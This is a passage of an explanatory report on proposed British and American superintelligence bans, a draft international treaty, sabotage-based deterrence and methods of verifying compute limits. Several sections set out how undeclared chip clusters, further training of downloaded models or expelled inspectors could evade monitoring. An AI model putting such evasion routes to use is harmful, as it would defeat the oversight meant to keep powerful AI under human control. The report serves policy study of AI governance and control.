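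Whether a model meets the new definition of superintelligence depends on whom the court compares it with, although *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Ganglani, 2026) maintains that no current model comes close. Suppose a court accepted a list of 100 cognitive tasks, and a model beat the average adult at 70 of them but the leading specialist at only 30. It would be superintelligent if compared with the average adult, but well short if compared with the specialists. Lawyers would also dispute which tasks belonged on the list, and whether the "system" was a single model or a thousand copies working together with software tools.

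The bill's alternative test covers any system that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Nobody can check for that ability directly, so a court would have to rely on experts who extrapolate from narrower experiments.

The British definition avoids comparisons with human intelligence, but it may cover systems that few people would call superintelligent. A system can meet it without being good at most things or acting on its own. For example, a model that could break into several ministries' networks when a hostile user told it to could seriously damage national security by circumventing the agencies that defend those networks, even if it was useless at most human jobs. The wording allows a life sentence in such a case, though a judge might hesitate to impose one given the bill's title.

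| Definition | What the system must be able to do | Does it cover models of late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute statement (2025) | Significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | No |
| Sanders and Casar's summary (3 September 2026) | Match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks | Probably |
| American bill as introduced, first test | Outperform people in most domains or tasks | Depends on which people and which tasks |
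| American bill as introduced, second test | Destroy or disempower humanity | Probably not, but nobody can test it directly |
| British bill | Seriously damage national security by overcoming or evading state authorities | Arguably, for the models best at hacking |
| British kill-switch amendment | Compromise national security on its own, escape oversight and upend international stability | Probably not, because it must do all three |

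The broader definitions would let an authority act earlier, but they would also criminalise ordinary research. Under the Future of Life Institute's narrower definition, an authority would have to prove that a system outperformed all humans at nearly everything, and by then it might be too late to prosecute its makers.

### A model that turns out to be good at hacking

Suppose the British bill is law and all its regulations are in place. A laboratory in London trains a general-purpose model to write better software. Its previous model could break into 20 of 100 test networks without human help. The new one can break into 60, although nobody set out to improve this ability.

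The model might not meet the bill's definition of superintelligence, but a prosecutor would not have to show that it did. Under the draft, an activity counts as facilitating superintelligence if it is designed to materially improve one of the four skills, which include breaking into computer systems.

| Possible offence | What a prosecutor would have to prove | Most severe penalty |
|---|---|---|
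| Intentionally facilitating superintelligence | The laboratory designed the training to make the model materially better at breaking into systems | Life in prison |
| Recklessly facilitating superintelligence | There was a substantial risk of facilitating it, and the laboratory failed to consider the risk properly or took it unreasonably | Life in prison |
| Automating AI research | AI systems directed a substantial part of the work, and no person approved each material stage | Life in prison |
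| Failing to take prescribed precautions | The laboratory omitted a required step without a reasonable excuse | A fine |

The first charge would probably fail on these facts, because the prosecutor would find no messages, training data or rewards that showed a plan to improve the model's hacking. The laboratory could still be in trouble if it had forecast the jump, because English law lets a jury infer that people intended a result they knew to be virtually certain. However, the word "designed" suggests that the bill requires an actual purpose.

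The outcome would be different if the laboratory had trained the model to break into hospital networks, even to help the hospitals repair them, because an intended benefit is no defence under the draft. Cybersecurity companies could therefore face life sentences for work that makes systems safer, unless their tools could find flaws but not exploit them independently.

Recklessness is the more likely charge here. The jump from 20 networks to 60 would create a presumption that the risk was substantial. If the laboratory had also ignored a relevant precaution, such as removing working attack code from its training data, the two together would establish recklessness unless the defence produced evidence to the contrary. If it had taken every prescribed precaution, the prosecutor would need to show that a reasonable laboratory with the same knowledge and resources would have stopped. Evidence that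 it had ignored warnings and test results would help prove this.

A laboratory therefore has a good chance of acquittal only if it was careful, much as under the negligence rule in Shavell's model.

The laboratory's actions after seeing the results could matter more than the original training. If it kept improving the model, it could no longer claim that they were unexpected, and each further day of work would count as a separate offence.

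Employees could be guilty too. The draft treats anyone who was partly responsible for a company's offence, or took part in it, as having committed it. To escape liability, they would have to show that they did not intend to contribute to an offence, could not reasonably have known that they might be contributing to one, and took all reasonable steps to avoid doing so. An engineer who had guessed that the training data would improve the model's hacking would fail the second condition, even if they had objected.

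Under the American bill, an identical laboratory in California would be in breach if it trained the model during the pause using at least 10^25 operations. The hacking would be irrelevant, and a prosecutor would need to prove only how much computation the laboratory used and when.

The ban would be harder to apply to a smaller model that could hack. Roll Call does not list hacking among the precursor characteristics, but Sanders and Casar's summary includes unauthorised cyberattacks among the dangerous capabilities whose removal the new department would supervise. The laboratory would then probably have to remove the model's ability to hack, and it might not manage this without also making the model worse at writing secure software.

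The summary does not specify what a defendant must have known or intended. American courts usually require some guilty knowledge even when a criminal statute does not mention it. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove a man knew his rifle could fire automatically. By the same reasoning, they might have to prove that an executive knew what a model could do. That would protect people who were surprised by a model's abilities, but it would also reward executives who avoided learning about them.

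### Fines, dissolution and prison

Under the British draft, a company that developed superintelligence or automated AI research could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is greater. If the example company had a turnover of £20 billion, the maximum fine would be £2 billion. A court could add up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about £2.7 million for this company, for each day the offence continued.

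A maximum fine of £2 billion still would not deter a breach worth £2 billion, because even certain punishment would only cancel the gain. If the offence continued for a year, daily fines would raise the maximum to £3 billion, which would deter the breach only if the chance of punishment exceeded 67%.

The court would also have to order the company to forfeit the model's weights, training data and computer hardware, and would normally have them destroyed. For a company that had spent billions on a model, this could cost more than the fine. It would also remove the danger if no copies survived. If the company had rented its chips, the owner of the data centre would presumably fight the order.

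Sanders and Casar propose a "corporate death penalty", which Ganglani explains as dissolution by court order. If dissolution cost the owners of the example company its entire 40 billion in assets, a 5% chance of it would offset a gain of 2 billion. But a dissolved company's property, including the model's weights, normally goes to its creditors and then its shareholders. Dissolution would therefore have to come with an order to destroy any forbidden system. The sponsors want the new department to supervise that destruction.

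A penalty this severe is also hard to use. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which employed tens of thousands of people, collapsed after its conviction in 2002 for obstructing justice in the Enron scandal. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, when almost nothing was left of the firm. A prosecutor might reasonably hesitate to do the same to an AI company if hospitals and banks relied on its models.

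A prison sentence punishes the people who make the decisions, and they cannot pass it on to shareholders as they can a fine. The American maximum is 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. The British draft sets a maximum of life, and the court must consider how much authority the offender had and what they did to reduce the risk.

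However, severe sentences could discourage staff from recording what they find. The British draft addresses this with a self-reporting scheme for accidental results and immunity for whistleblowers who acted in good faith. The law would take effect three months after royal assent, but the Home Secretary would have six months to set up both schemes. So for up to three months, employees could commit some of the offences without having a protected way to report them.

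### Objections and the sponsors' replies

The most serious objection is that people could go to prison for work they could not have known was illegal. Ganglani points out that recursive self-improvement has no clear boundary, since even software that automatically adjusts a model's training settings is a weak form of it. In response to a related worry, Casar said the bill would not pause all AI. That limits how many people the law would affect, but researchers working near the boundary could still be unable to tell whether their work was legal.

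The British draft handles this better, because the Home Secretary would publish required precautions, and a laboratory that followed them would be much safer from prosecution. Regulations could also specify test scores as evidence of a material improvement. The American department could do something similar through its rules, and until then companies would at least know clearly from the compute threshold which training runs to avoid.

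Casar also defended compulsory limits, saying that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". According to Fortune, the bill's supporters include a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who spoke in a personal capacity.

The second objection is that research would move abroad. President Trump told the UN in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory pause at home without an international agreement. Sanders answered that a driver racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes. But if only one country stops, others may continue, possibly with disastrous results for everyone. Both bills would therefore require their governments to seek an international ban, and the American one would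 also support it with export controls.

A ban in the United States would stop many of the leading developers even if no other country joined. A British ban would stop fewer, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The offences in the British bill apply only where a substantial part of the technical, computing, operational or organisational steps takes place in the UK. London researchers who designed a training run for a data centre in Texas could therefore be liable, but their employer could move the whole project to California. Unlike the EU AI Act, the bill does not make companies comply as a condition of access to the national market. A foreign company could probably offer a superintelligence to British users from servers abroad without committing an offence.

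Sobel's argument applies even if development continues in other countries. He told Parliament that a superintelligence built in Britain would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". A domestic ban would prevent that danger and give Britain more credibility in negotiations. It would offer little protection against a superintelligence built elsewhere, which could reach British infrastructure over the internet.

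Neither bill has much chance of passing in its present form. Sobel's is a private member's bill, which rarely becomes law without government support. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that MPs often use such bills to draw attention to an issue. When the House of Lords debated superintelligence in January 2026, the government did not commit to a moratorium. Sobel has since joined more than 125 parliamentarians who support ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI, still a small minority of the two houses.

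The American bill will lapse with the current Congress in January 2027, and Trump could veto a new version. Even some campaigners for AI safety have reservations. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

Legislators could adopt the more practical parts separately. For example, the British registers of computing customers and the emergency directions would work without a criminal ban, and authorities could use them without first proving in court that a system was superintelligent.

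## How would an international ban be enforced against states?

The international ban that the British and American bills seek would have to be enforced differently from a national law. A government can fine a company, seize its chips and imprison its executives, but no authority has that power over governments. If a state broke an agreement on AI, the other states would have to find out, agree on a response and carry it out themselves.

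An early draft treaty left most questions of enforcement open. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban on military and civilian AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and regulation of those above 10^21. States would declare their large concentrations of chips and report suspected violations to the UN Security Council, but they would commit only to negotiate in good faith about creating a body to check compliance. Miotti went on to lead ControlAI, which drafted the British bill.

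The most detailed design so far is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Their draft has fifteen articles and sets out the consequences for a state that breaks them, up to military action. They want it to apply everywhere because they estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would probably gain a couple of years before the next developer did.

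### What states would have to give up

Under the MIRI draft, each member would promise not to build superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can directly check whether an AI meets this definition, or the similar test in the American bill, so the draft allows members to assume that anyone who exceeds its limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. An accuser therefore has to prove only that the work exceeded a limit.

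Under the draft, developers could freely train a model with up to 10^22 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they would need approval and monitoring. Above 10^24 FLOP, they could not train at all unless the agreement's technical body made an exception for something like medical technology or self-driving cars. This ceiling is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, took about three times as much computation as the ceiling allows.

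By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using these models, because many of the weights are public and no government can recall them. But the ban would limit further training of each model to 10^23 FLOP, so existing chatbots would not improve much.

Within 120 days, each state would also have to move every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities open to foreign inspectors. Private owners would still own their chips and could use them remotely. States would announce transfers 14 days in advance, and would count a broken chip as a working one until inspectors certified that it had been destroyed. If inspectors could not tell what a facility's chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement, which would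 give those countries a strong reason to join.

Limits on chips would fail if better methods let small clusters match large ones, so the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training across scattered sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned research, and each would set penalties for its own researchers. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

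Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and that a government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They reply that without an agreement, superintelligence would put far more power in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. That comparison favours the agreement only if someone would otherwise build superintelligence and keep control of it.

### Why sixteen chips?

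The limit on undeclared clusters has to fit the limits on training. In a large training run, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second, so a cluster of n chips needs

t = C / (n × 4 × 10^14)

seconds to perform C FLOP. Sixteen chips perform 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP a second. Scher and colleagues assume a higher speed, which developers can reach by calculating with less precise numbers.

| Training computation | Rule above this level | Time on 16 H100s | Time at the higher speed |
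|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | No further training of existing models | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| 10^24 FLOP | No training of new models | 5 years | 2 years |

An undeclared cluster of 16 chips is too slow to train a forbidden new model in any useful time. But it can exceed the monitoring threshold in less than three weeks, so a government would have to learn of that breach in some other way.

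The limit on further training is easier to evade. A small group could download a powerful model and train it further, exceeding 10^23 FLOP within six months on chips that it never had to declare. This matters more now than when MIRI published the draft, because the downloadable models of late 2026 are much more capable.

Halving the limit to eight chips would double all these times. Scher and colleagues accept that this may become necessary, but smaller clusters are harder to find. They think intelligence services can probably locate a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to trace. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the 16-chip limit would affect almost no hobbyists, though it would affect some university laboratories.

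A government could cheat faster by expelling the inspectors from a declared data centre than by using small hidden clusters. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours and 10^26 in 29 days. Concentrating chips in a few known places makes such a breach obvious and gives other states a target, but it also leaves the host government in physical control of the chips.

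### Who would make the decisions?

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and both would have to agree to every decision. A technical body under the council would coordinate monitoring and propose changes to the rules. In an emergency, the body's director could tighten a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

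Anyone who wanted to train a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would also need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A start-up in Texas would thus need a Chinese official's permission to train a model far smaller than today's leading ones. The technical body could presume approval for activities it considered safe, which would reduce disputes. Even so, it is hard to imagine Congress or the Chinese government letting the other country veto training runs on its own soil.

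### From a suspicion to the use of force

Suppose satellite images show that a factory in a member state uses far more electricity than its declared business would need, and a neighbouring country suspects that it contains hidden AI chips. Under the draft, the dispute could go through five steps:

1. The neighbour notifies the suspected state, the council and the head of the technical body. The suspected state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain.
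2. If the explanation is unconvincing, the neighbour can request a challenge inspection. Once the council agrees, the state has 24 hours to let inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials from other members can watch the site and search vehicles that leave it.
3. If the council finds a violation, it can impose closer monitoring or require the state to give up hardware.
4. Members can apply trade restrictions, asset restrictions and visa bans, and appeal to the UN Security Council.
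5. As a last resort, members can take "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

If the state used its full five days to reply, about six days could pass before an inspector entered the factory, plus however long the council took to decide. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would need 29 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, so inspectors might well arrive first. A cluster of 10,000 would need less than three days, so inspectors would arrive too late to prevent the breach.

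Enforcers might still be in time to prevent the danger. The same 10,000 chips would need 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, the level that Anthropic now recommends as a threshold for frontier models. The draft's low ceiling therefore gives enforcers a few weeks between the first violation and a model trained with that much compute, although better training methods keep shrinking this margin.

The draft allows any member to take protective action, including force, without waiting for the council if there is "credible evidence" that a state or other actor, inside or outside the agreement, is trying to build superintelligence or is about to. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the member must try milder measures first, except in emergencies. An attacking member must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not annex territory or try to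 replace the government. Other members promise not to treat the attack as aggression or to retaliate, and the council reviews it afterwards.

Because of the presumption about intent, even a training run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would in principle count as an attempt to build superintelligence. Proportionality should rule out bombing a data centre over a run that small, but the attacking state would be the first to judge whether a strike was proportionate.

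### Leaving the agreement

A state could withdraw with 12 months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. During that year it would have to surrender or disable its declared clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment, under supervision, so that it could not build superintelligence after leaving. Other countries could still take protective action against it afterwards.

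A state that left over a trade dispute might accept those terms, but one that left to build superintelligence would want to keep its chips. In 12 months, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform more than 10^27 FLOP. The notice period would restrain such a state only if other states were willing to attack it or impose very heavy sanctions.

Scher and colleagues suggest stronger barriers that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's chips. New chips could require regular approval from several countries to keep working, much like the authorisations Aguirre proposes for licensing. Countries could also put important data centres in a third country, which could confiscate them. These barriers would work without military action, but a rival could also use them to shut down a country's AI services during an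 unrelated conflict.

### Sabotage instead of a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage already restrains states without any treaty. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang has since become Meta's AI chief.

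*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival controlled it. The state would therefore disable the project before completion, and a rival that expected this would have little reason to start. The state would first use spies to learn about the project. Hackers or bribed insiders could then corrupt its training data or make its chips fail more often. After that, the state could openly attack the cooling or power supply, and finally it could bomb the data centre, though the paper describes bombing as probably unnecessary. The paper also argues that a state probably could not protect its project by burying it, which would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and take several times as long as ordinary construction.

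Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a moratorium without verification as "toothless" and expect states to break any treaty that isn't backed by the threat of force. MIRI's draft treaty provides for both inspections and force, which makes it similar in some ways to their own proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). To maintain MAIM, states would have to make clear how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities, and agree not to fortify them. They could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections of one another's projects.

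MIRI's draft and MAIM differ mainly in how a state learns that it has gone too far. The draft sets a limit in FLOP and a procedure. Under MAIM, each rival decides for itself which projects are "destabilizing", so the arrangement has almost no obligation, precision or delegation by the measures of Abbott and colleagues. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that nobody knows where states' red lines on AI lie, or how severely they would react to an attack on their AI infrastructure. A government could therefore provoke an attack by starting a training run it considered routine.

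The threat of losing a project may also be a weak deterrent. Suppose a state spends C on a project, values success at V, and expects its rivals to disable the project with probability p. Its average gain is (1 − p) × V − C, so the project stops being worthwhile when

p > 1 − C / V.

If the state values success at ten times the cost, its rivals need a better than 90% chance of stopping it to deter it. At a hundred times the cost, they need a better than 99% chance. The state's fear of losing control of its own AI, or of a wider war, would make deterrence easier. But if the state values success highly enough, the threat of sabotage will not deter it, and rivals will have to carry out the sabotage, perhaps repeatedly.

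The threat of sabotage might delay superintelligence for as long as sabotage remained possible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that AI projects could become very resistant to cyberattacks and other covert methods. Deterrence would then rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, which they consider dangerously unstable.

### The danger of war

MIRI's agreement would face the same problem if a nuclear power broke it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research. But they think either country might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, to stop the other gaining a decisive advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI were visibly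 improving itself very quickly.

The threat of force is least credible early on, when a limited strike could do the most good, and becomes credible once leaders are frightened and short of time, when miscalculation is most likely. The two sides may also disagree about who is ahead, since AI capabilities are much harder to measure than missile arsenals.

Scher and colleagues reply that states will act against grave threats whether or not a treaty mentions such action. They prefer to state the conditions for it openly, to make the deterrent clearer and limit its misuse. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement adds that inspections, dispute procedures and an orderly way to withdraw give states alternatives to war.

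The fixed threshold is a good argument for preferring the agreement to MAIM, because it gives governments an early, shared reason to send inspectors or impose sanctions. But the threshold doesn't make it safer to strike a nuclear power. Members could threaten force convincingly against weaker countries, but much less so against the two that lead AI development. The promise not to retaliate would bind only members, so a country outside the agreement would remain free to retaliate as it chose.

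### Would the use of force be legal?

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against one another, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise it, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". MIRI's draft cites Article 51 and argues that superintelligence could arrive so fast, and do so much harm, that self-defence may require acting first.

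A training run is not an armed attack, however. Some governments accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but far fewer accept it against a capability that another state might acquire. In 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel for bombing an Iraqi nuclear reactor, although Israel claimed self-defence.

The agreement could not remove this difficulty by declaring protective actions lawful. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a state's Charter obligations prevail over its other treaties. A treaty also cannot take away the rights of a country that never joined it. Members could argue that they had consented to such attacks on their own territory, but it is doubtful that a state can validly consent years in advance.

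A Security Council resolution would be the safest legal basis. An agreement between the United States and China would remove two potential vetoes, but Russia, France or Britain could still block the resolution. The draft lists an appeal to the Security Council among the steps that should normally come before force, but it does not require the appeal to succeed.

Some forms of sabotage raise fewer legal problems than a missile strike. A cyberattack that ruined a training run without causing physical damage might not count as a use of force, though many governments would still consider it a violation of their sovereignty.

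The choice of targets would also be contentious. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* asks whether AI companies and scientists would become lawful targets if an army relied on their systems. The laws of war protect civilians unless they take a direct part in hostilities, and allow attacks on a building only if it contributes effectively to military action. A commercial data centre training a new model would not clearly meet that test. The draft requires members to minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The laws of war are stricter, because they forbid attacks expected to harm civilians excessively compared with the military advantage.

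### What if the United States or China is the suspect?

China and the United States could each refuse to approve inspections of their own sites and block findings against themselves or their allies. If the United States bombed a data centre without good cause, it could stop the council from censuring it.

Another version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids this by proposing a 15-member council that could order an inspection by simple majority. Five seats would go to the permanent members of the Security Council and ten to elected countries.

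Scher and colleagues defend the two-member council by arguing that no agreement would work without the United States and China, and that a small council can change the rules quickly. Neither country would have to rely on the council for information, because each would run its own verification with its intelligence agencies and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both. All members would also promise not to interfere with one another's satellites. Inspectors would be present at declared facilities all the time, and their presence would not require a vote.

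Under majority voting, a nuclear power that lost the vote could still keep inspectors out, and the other states would face the same choice between sanctions and force. Its refusal would at least be a clear violation, whereas a veto in the two-member council is lawful.

The small council probably does more damage to the other members. India, Japan and France would have to accept restrictions on their own companies and researchers without a vote on those limits. Access to AI chips might persuade them to sign anyway, but resentment would make them more likely to withdraw later.

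### Is there any political will?

Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to stop, and in the version they published in July 2026 they still state that the political will does not exist. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that such a project would provoke China, which would not wait for the United States to finish it. President Trump has since rejected international governance of AI at the UN. China looks somewhat more promising, because Rendall and colleagues conclude that it does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence.

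MIRI replies that political support for many policies appears suddenly, and that a near miss, public pressure or a better understanding of the risks could create it. The intrusion at Hugging Face was arguably such a near miss, but none of the governments that responded proposed anything close to this agreement.

The draft comes with a gradual path, which Scher and colleagues present as one possible scenario:

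- The United States and China jointly promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each begins to track its own chips.
- They set up secure lines between senior officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems, and warn each other before very large training runs.
- They negotiate limits on training, chips and research, and test ways to verify them.
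- The full agreement takes effect, and other countries join.
- Researchers and governments use the time to make superintelligence safe, and build it only once they have succeeded.

The early steps would be useful even if the later ones never happened. For example, if a government gave advance warning of a large training run, its rival would be less likely to mistake the run for a secret bid for dominance. The two governments would also get some practice in checking each other's statements before either had to give anything up.

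But a gradual path takes time, and Scher and colleagues also argue against waiting, because more chips would spread around the world and developers might train a dangerous model before the limits took effect. The version on the book's website advises against smaller steps that leave AI development running, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand.

The agreement mainly restricts how people train new models and leaves them free to run existing ones. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not seem capable enough to contribute much to creating superintelligence. METR has since attributed most of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI. If existing models can do a large part of AI research, states would also have to control what people use them for. Scher and colleagues expect this to require more invasive measures than any in the draft.

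## Can a forbidden training run or research project be detected?

Most plans for verification start with hardware, because nobody can see an algorithm from outside the building where it runs. A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from very few factories. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues base most of their proposals on chips because data and algorithms are much harder to control. In July 2025 they judged that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort.

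In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide detection into tracking new chips, finding undeclared existing chips, and checking what declared chips are used for. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as the amount of forbidden computation shrinks.

| Method | What it can show | What it misses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | Who bought how many chips | Resale, smuggling, and what the chips do | Partly in use |
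| Satellite images | Large data centres | Small sites, and the work inside any site | Works today |
| Electricity records | Large, constant loads | Whether the load is AI | Works today if utilities cooperate |
| On-site inspection | Which chips are present and how they are connected | Most of what the software does | Possible today with the host's consent |
| Checks built into chips | Where a chip is, or which program it ran | Older chips without the feature | Some features exist; new ones need years |
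| Recorders on the network | Whether declared work matches the data traffic | Undeclared data centres | In research |
| Re-running samples of declared work | Whether the operator's records are true | Work on undeclared chips | In research |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and their purpose | Anything insiders keep quiet about | Possible today, but unreliable |

### Finding the chips

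AI chips depend on unusually few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Governments could therefore track each new chip from the factory to a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier chips, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed.

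If AI chip sales keep growing fast, a register that covered only new chips would soon include most of the world's AI computing power. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, the register would cover about 60% of all the AI computing power ever sold after one year (1 − 1/2.5) and 84% after two.

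Older chips are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them, but located the buildings for only 15%. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If 1% of those were as fast as H100s and worked together, they could perform 10^25 FLOP in a month.

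Inspecting only the famous laboratories would miss much of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta together probably used less than half of it at the end of 2025.

Cooling equipment makes a large data centre recognisable in satellite images. A site with 10,000 H100s turns about 10 megawatts (MW) of electricity into heat, and removing that heat requires cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The building needs only about 2,000 square metres, and few buildings that small have such equipment. The researcher Joshua Clymer built an image classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed every smaller one.

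The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions with the training speed used earlier, 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second for each H100.

| H100s | Power | Visible cooling | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
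| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on a hospital | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |

Satellites can help enforce a limit of 10^26 FLOP, because a site too small to recognise would need years to reach it. They are much less useful for the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty, which 1,000 chips in an ordinary building could exceed in a month.

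These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the larger ones would be difficult to hide. They caution that their threshold of 10,000 H100s for satellite detection rests on one public study. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Electricity records are hard to interpret because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines draw power steadily day and night, as data centres do. The world has an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW. Suppose that 10 of 20,000 such sites are secret AI clusters, and that an analysis of power use catches 90% of the secret ones but wrongly flags 2% of the others. It would produce 9 correct alarms and about 400 false ones. Inspectors would need further evidence, such as chip sales or a tip from an employee,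 to decide which sites to inspect.

### Checking what declared chips compute

Once inspectors are inside a data centre, they can count the chips, examine the cables and install cameras and power meters. MIRI's draft requires any chips that inspectors cannot verify to be switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a reliable last resort, since all the chips in a building can lose power at once. However, their analysis covers only technical feasibility and assumes that the inspectors are still there.

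Checking the computation itself is harder. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that developers save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training, along with the data used. An inspector could pick one interval at random, repeat the training from the earlier copy and see whether the result matched the later copy. Repeating one interval takes a small fraction of the original computing power. But the developer would have to reveal its weights, data and methods, which are its most valuable secrets.

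Harack and colleagues outline a way to protect those secrets:

1. As a data centre works, its chips or network equipment calculate short codes from the data they handle and give the codes to the inspecting state. A code reveals nothing useful about the data, but anyone who later sees the data can check that it matches.
2. The inspecting state chooses some declared work to examine, and the operator sends the full records to a neutral data centre that both states have built and guard together.
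3. Computers there confirm that the records match the codes, then run the agreed tests on them.
4. Each state learns whether the work complied with the rules, without seeing the other's data.

Some leading chips already have "confidential computing" features that could produce such codes. New features would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips, and companies such as NVIDIA and Huawei might have to help. Nobody can examine the full structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so China could reasonably worry that an American chip contained something besides the verification feature.

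Separate recorders on the network avoid much of this. They can use older, simpler technology that both sides could manufacture together, and Harack and colleagues think engineers might design and deploy them in as little as several months. The cost and difficulty of fitting them to every large data centre are unknown. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper from a leading machine-learning conference, develops this approach. Recorders capture and timestamp codes for all traffic into and out of a cluster, and the operator must later show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. The method would expose an undeclared job on a monitored cluster, but the paper does not cover undeclared chips.

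### What insiders can reveal

People can report things that no instrument measures, such as a project's purpose. Governments could set up interviews and whistleblower protections much faster than new hardware. Scher and colleagues rely on both to enforce their limits on research, because a researcher can have a forbidden idea without using any chips. Harack and colleagues would not let an agreement depend on such methods alone, because people are unreliable sources and access to them creates security risks for the inspected state.

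Large secret projects are harder to hide because more people could report them. If each of 500 people who know about a project has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is over 99%. With 20 people, it falls to about 18%. A government would try to select loyal staff and frighten the rest, so the real chances could be much lower. Automating research also makes a report less likely, because fewer people need to know about the project.

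### Chip tracking and smuggling

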